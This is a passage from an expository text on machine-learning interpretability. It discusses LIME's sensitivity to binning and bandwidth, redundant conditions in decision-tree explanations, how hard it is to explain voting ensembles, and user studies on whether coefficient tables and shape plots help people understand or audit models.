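The number of bins also matters. With five bins instead of four, a case near the middle of a feature's range falls in the central bin, whose mean is about the same as the average of the others, so the factor is close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten features, where changing from four bins to five made all ten coefficients nearly vanish. They object that a change of binning should not erase a meaningful feature. They are right if users take a zero to mean that the model ignores the feature. But a zero is sensible if users want to know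 why this case differs from the average, because the feature contributes little to that difference when its value is near average. Interventional SHAP would also give a value near zero.

### Bandwidth

For a linear model, the bandwidth does not affect the coefficients from LIME's default version, but it does affect those from the variant that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed first. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they weight each point by its actual distance from the case instead of counting mismatched bins. They applied this variant to f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, a model with ten features, eight of which have no effect. With a bandwidth of 1, LIME returned about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the model's two coefficients are equal in size. With a bandwidth of 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation.

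This happens because the weighted points are centred between the case and the average of the data, and a larger bandwidth moves this centre towards the average. LIME compares the points inside the case's bin with those outside it. When the centre reaches the middle of the bin, the points on either side balance and the coefficient is zero. If the centre moves further, the coefficient changes sign.

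The default version's coefficients can also change sign with the bandwidth when the model is nonlinear, as Garreau and von Luxburg found with a model of wine data. They recommend a large bandwidth and consider the default bandwidth satisfactory. But a large bandwidth makes the surrogate less local. At the default they state, a point that shares none of the case's bins still has about half the weight of a point that shares all of them.

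### Conditions a tree does not need

A decision tree appears to explain its own predictions, because one can list the conditions on the path from the root to the leaf for each prediction. Some of these conditions may be unnecessary, and removing them shortens the explanation without reducing its fidelity.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives an example from a standard teaching dataset about whether to play tennis. If humidity is normal, the tree predicts "play". If humidity is high, it predicts "play" when the sky is overcast and "don't play" when it is sunny or raining. On a humid, overcast day, the path through the tree is "humidity is high and the sky is overcast". But the tree predicts "play" on every overcast day, so the humidity condition is redundant. It could also mislead a reader into thinking that high humidity is a reason to play, when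 the tree predicts "don't play" only if humidity is high.

We can find such conditions by removing one from the path and checking every path that leads to a different prediction. If each of those paths still contradicts a remaining condition, we leave the removed one out. Otherwise, we put it back and try the next one. In the example, the only path to "don't play" requires sun or rain. "Overcast" contradicts this by itself, so that condition is enough.

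Even a well-built decision tree can have redundant conditions in its paths. Suppose a model predicts "yes" if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or x₃ and x₄ are both 1, and so on through many pairs. A tree has to check the pairs in some order. If only the last pair satisfies the rule, the path can include every feature, although two are enough to guarantee the answer. Izza and colleagues prove that the number of redundant conditions can grow without limit as features are added, even in a tree where removing any node would change the predictions.

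In experiments on public datasets, trees of at most six levels from a commercial tool had redundant conditions in an average of 32 percent of their paths, and trees from an older program had them in 47 percent. The 2022 paper found at least one such path in each of 24 example trees from textbooks and articles, and also in trees that other researchers had optimised to be small. In one deep tree for thyroid disease, a path had 40 conditions, but conditions on five or six features were enough.

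Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. Their own method weakens that conclusion, because it removes the redundant conditions in less than a third of a second per tree on average. The shortened explanations must still hold for every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur, so a condition may remain only to rule out a case such as a retired ten-year-old.

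### Models that vote

You can easily check whether some feature values guarantee a decision when the model is a single linear classifier with yes-or-no features. You set each of the other features to whichever value most favours the opposite decision, and if the decision doesn't change, it is guaranteed. This may not work if several linear models vote, because the worst value for one model can be the best for another.

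Suppose three features are free to vary and add 3, 5 and 8 to a total when they are "yes". One model votes to change the decision if the total is at least 11, the other votes to change it if the total is at most 11, and both must agree. The decision can change only if some of the numbers add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. This is easy to check with three numbers, but with hundreds of large numbers it is the subset-sum problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

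Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) use this problem in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* to prove that some questions become intractable with only two linear models. They studied five questions about a single decision. In the table, "fast" means that a method exists whose running time grows as a fixed power of the model's size. "Intractable" means that no such method works for all cases, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

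| Question | One tree | A fixed number of voting trees | Voting linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these feature values guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | Intractable from two |
| How few features could reverse it by changing? | Fast | Fast | Intractable from two |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | Intractable | Intractable | Fast for one, intractable for five |
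| If some features are fixed, how often does it stay the same? | Fast | Fast | Intractable even for one |
| What are the features' Shapley values? | Fast | Fast | Intractable even for one |

The last entry is consistent with the simple formula for a linear model's SHAP values, because the formula applies to the model's score, whereas Bassan and colleagues consider the yes-or-no decision after a cut-off. Even for that decision, the calculation for one linear model is fast if its weights are small whole numbers, as in a typical scorecard. With several models, the difficulty also comes from combining them by vote. Averaging the scores of two linear models instead gives another linear model.

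A few trees remain manageable because one can go through the combinations of their leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations. A hundred trees with only four leaves each could have 4¹⁰⁰, so making the trees smaller does not help if there are many of them. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when exact explanations matter. (Trees that each use a single feature are an exception, since their votes add up to an additive model.)

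These results concern the worst case as models grow. With ten yes-or-no features, a computer can check all 1,024 combinations. For larger votes of linear models, exact answers may take too long to compute, and an approximation such as a surrogate may be the only practical choice.

### Disagreement behind a high average

Fidelity is usually an average over many cases, and the cases that matter may be few. If a model flags 0.2 percent of card payments as fraud, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with the model 99.8 percent of the time but explains none of the flags.

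The card-fraud results of Lumadjeng and colleagues include a real example of this defect. They converted the scores from each version of the equation into probabilities and measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual fraud rates. The error rounded to 0.000 for all five versions, which they take as a sign that simplified scores can give reliable probabilities. But the scorecard's area under the precision–recall curve was only 0.018, against 0.677 for the full equation. When fraud is this rare, giving every payment the same probability of 0.0017 would also produce almost no calibration error.

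A surrogate also tends to disagree with the model most often near the model's cut-off. Suppose a bank approves applicants for whom 3x₁ − 2x₂ is above zero and explains its decisions with the surrogate 1.4x₁, which is above zero whenever x₁ is. If the features are jointly normal, the two disagree on about 23 percent of applicants overall, but on only 1 percent of those with x₁ = 2 and 45 percent of those with x₁ = 0.1. The surrogate would approve nearly a quarter of the applicants the bank refuses, so it cannot explain those refusals. Before using a surrogate to explain refusals, the bank should measure fidelity separately among refused applicants and those close to the cut-off.

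## Do these displays help people understand a model?

An analyst can measure a surrogate's fidelity without showing it to anyone, but researchers have to run experiments with people to find out whether a display helps them. The result depends on what the researchers ask participants to do. An experiment may test whether people feel they understand a model, whether they can predict its output, or whether they notice when its output is wrong, and people can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Researchers also measure how closely people follow a model's advice, but this is harder to interpret because people should follow the advice only when it is good.

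### Guessing apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. The workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments, with the same eight features listed for each. In the first experiment, the model used either two features or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Its rounded predictions were the same on nearly every apartment. The two-feature model was

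price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One group of the 1,250 workers in this experiment had no model. The others practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the real price.

Workers who saw the two coefficients guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw all eight did worst, even compared with workers who saw none. The coefficient for the total number of rooms may have confused them, because it was negative as a result of that number's correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms.

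Understanding the simple model did not lead people to follow it. On ordinary apartments, workers who saw its two coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than workers with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had copied their model's predictions. Workers who saw the two coefficients reported slightly more confidence in the predictions (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but this difference was not significant in a repeat of the experiment with lower prices.

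The last apartment tested whether people would notice a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two-feature model predicted a price of about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than for the same apartment with one bathroom. Workers who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than workers who could not. The repeat experiment, with 750 people, gave the same result.

Two further experiments tested possible reasons for this. In the first, 1,000 new workers wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and visible coefficients no longer did any harm. In the second, 800 workers used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a red message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made people less likely to correct the price when there was no message, but the difference between visible and hidden coefficients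 was no longer significant among workers who saw it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They also suggest that workers who could predict the model's high price may have stayed close to their own guess. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the last experiment, which did not ask for such a guess.

The workers received a flat fee, so they earned no more for careful answers. They were also laypeople using one model in one housing market, and they saw coefficients rather than curves.

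### Faults that data scientists missed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, first observed 11 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each received a fitted model, its plots and census data on income. Six had the curves of an additive model made from small trees, and five had SHAP plots for a different tree-based model. The researchers had planted four faults in the data.

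| Planted fault | Practitioners who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for a tenth of high earners | 4 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Weekly hours cut into arbitrary bins | 3 |
| Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 |

The practitioners made only 11 of 44 possible discoveries, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a discovery. Yet the practitioners rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The replaced ages produced a spike at 38, and one practitioner said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

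Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Those who were shown the additive model's curves answered more factual questions about the plots correctly than those who were shown SHAP plots, and reported less mental effort. But only 1.9 percent of participants accurately explained what the score axis meant on the plots for single features, and 48 percent did not understand it at all.

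The researchers rearranged the feature names for about half the participants, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions or to rate it less ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

People who felt they understood more tended to answer more factual questions correctly (a correlation of 0.49). People with more experience also gave lower deployment ratings. The study is good evidence that practitioners can overtrust these displays, but it had no group without plots, so it cannot show whether the displays made people better or worse at finding faults. The deployment decision was also hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by approving a bad model.

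### Reading the curves

Later studies examined what makes a curve hard to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate from 1 to 9 how much mental effort it took to read curves from additive models. The study used 144 plots with the labels removed. The number of peaks and troughs in a curve explained 86.4 percent of the variance in the plots' average ratings.

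The ratings measure only how hard the plots felt, so we can't tell from them whether people read the plots correctly. The general public might also find the plots harder than the participants did, because the researchers excluded 26 of their 83 recruits who failed a graph-reading test. A curve that is easier to look at may hide a fault, as the smooth spline did with the filled-in values in the intensive-care data.

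*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested whether people read plots correctly. It presents a type of additive model that can give a feature several curves, each of which applies under a stated condition. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, 8 am adds 246 rentals on a working day but subtracts 122 on a day off. The usual alternative shows one main curve for the hour and a heat map for each of its interactions with other features.

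In the study, 25 people used each display to answer two multiple-choice questions about how the prediction changes with the hour. They got 54 percent right with the separate curves and 34 percent right with the main curve and heat maps. The gap was larger on the question of how long the prediction would take to fall by 50 rentals (40 percent versus 12 percent). With heat maps, the 13 people who called themselves advanced or expert did no better than the others.

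The comparison was not quite even, because everyone used the separate curves first and had practised on similar ones, but had no practice with heat maps. There were also only two questions per display. Still, the difficulty people had with interactions agrees with the user study in *FINCH*, where experienced practitioners found the display of interactions the hardest part to understand. Even with the better display, people in the 2026 study got nearly half the answers wrong.

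### Whether plots persuade people to use a model

People often reject an algorithm's predictions even when it is more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing a model's curves reduces this aversion. The 280 participants forecast hourly bicycle rentals in 20 cases, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. About half saw the curves of a six-feature additive model before they started. Everyone learned that the model's average error was about 80 bicycles.

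Of these people, 180 had to choose once between using the model for all 20 cases and relying on their own judgement. Sixty-four percent of those who had seen the curves chose the model, compared with 60 percent of those who had not. The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from about −11 to +18 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much clearer effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51 to 74 percent.

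The table shows the average forecasting error in each group. It includes another 100 people who always saw the model's prediction and could change it as much as they liked.

| Changes allowed to the model's prediction | Error, curves shown | Error, curves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Any | 96.6 | 102.7 |

Errors were lower with the curves in every row, but the overall difference was not significant. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. Participants saw the curves before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers measured their choices and accuracy but did not check whether they had studied or understood the curves.

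Like the apartment experiments, this study showed no clear effect of transparency on whether people follow a model. Bohlen and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, so the flat fee in the apartment experiments is probably not the only reason for the earlier result. Following the model was not always best, since 68 of the 280 participants had a lower average error than the model. All but one of those 68 had access to its predictions.

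### Coefficient tables and graphs

Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, compared regression tables with graphs by surveying 257 academic economists about a regression with one feature, X. (The journal version is Soyer and Hogarth (2012), *The illusion of predictability*.) Some economists saw the usual table of coefficients and standard errors, some saw that table with a scatter plot and the standard deviation of the residuals, and the rest saw only graphs.

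In one question, respondents had to estimate the probability that a person with X = 1 would have an outcome above 0.936, the lower end of the coefficient's 95 percent confidence interval. Someone who mistakes that interval for a range of individual outcomes would answer about 97 percent. The true probability is much lower because the interval reflects only uncertainty about the slope, and individuals are also scattered around the line. This scatter made up half of the outcome's variance in one version of the survey and three quarters in the other.

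Many of the economists ignored the scatter and were far too certain. Adding a graph to the table did not help much, but economists who had only graphs were much more accurate. The table seems to have distracted economists from the graph, much as visible coefficients may have distracted people from the odd apartment.

This is good evidence for showing the data, but weaker evidence for plotting a model's curves. A scatter plot shows how much individuals vary, while a partial dependence curve shows only average predictions. An effect display with partial residuals is closer to the scatter plots that helped the economists in the survey, but it would be harder to read with several features.

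None of these experiments tested marginal effects. They would probably help, because readers would not have to convert odds into probabilities themselves. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) criticizes logistic coefficients for requiring that conversion.

### Auditing a model and using one

Visible coefficients were most useful to the researchers themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the $350,000 coefficient for bathrooms to invent an apartment that the model would overprice, which they note would have been harder with a black box. The researchers had time, knew what a coefficient meant and were looking for a weakness, whereas their participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

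This difference probably matters more than whether a display is a table or a plot. There is good reason to show a model's workings to an auditor looking for a specific fault, but little reason to show them to someone deciding a single case, since none of these experiments found that seeing the workings reliably improved such decisions. The practitioners in the study by Kaur and colleagues fell somewhere in between. They had the expertise to audit a model, but many accepted what the plots showed and found reasons for it.

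The apartment experiments suggest two safeguards for people deciding single cases: asking for their own estimate before they see the model, and warning them when a case is unusual. The apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was an extrapolation, which software can often detect by comparing a case with the training data. But the researchers wrote their warnings by hand and showed them only when the model was badly wrong. Automatic warnings would include false alarms, so people might learn to ignore them.
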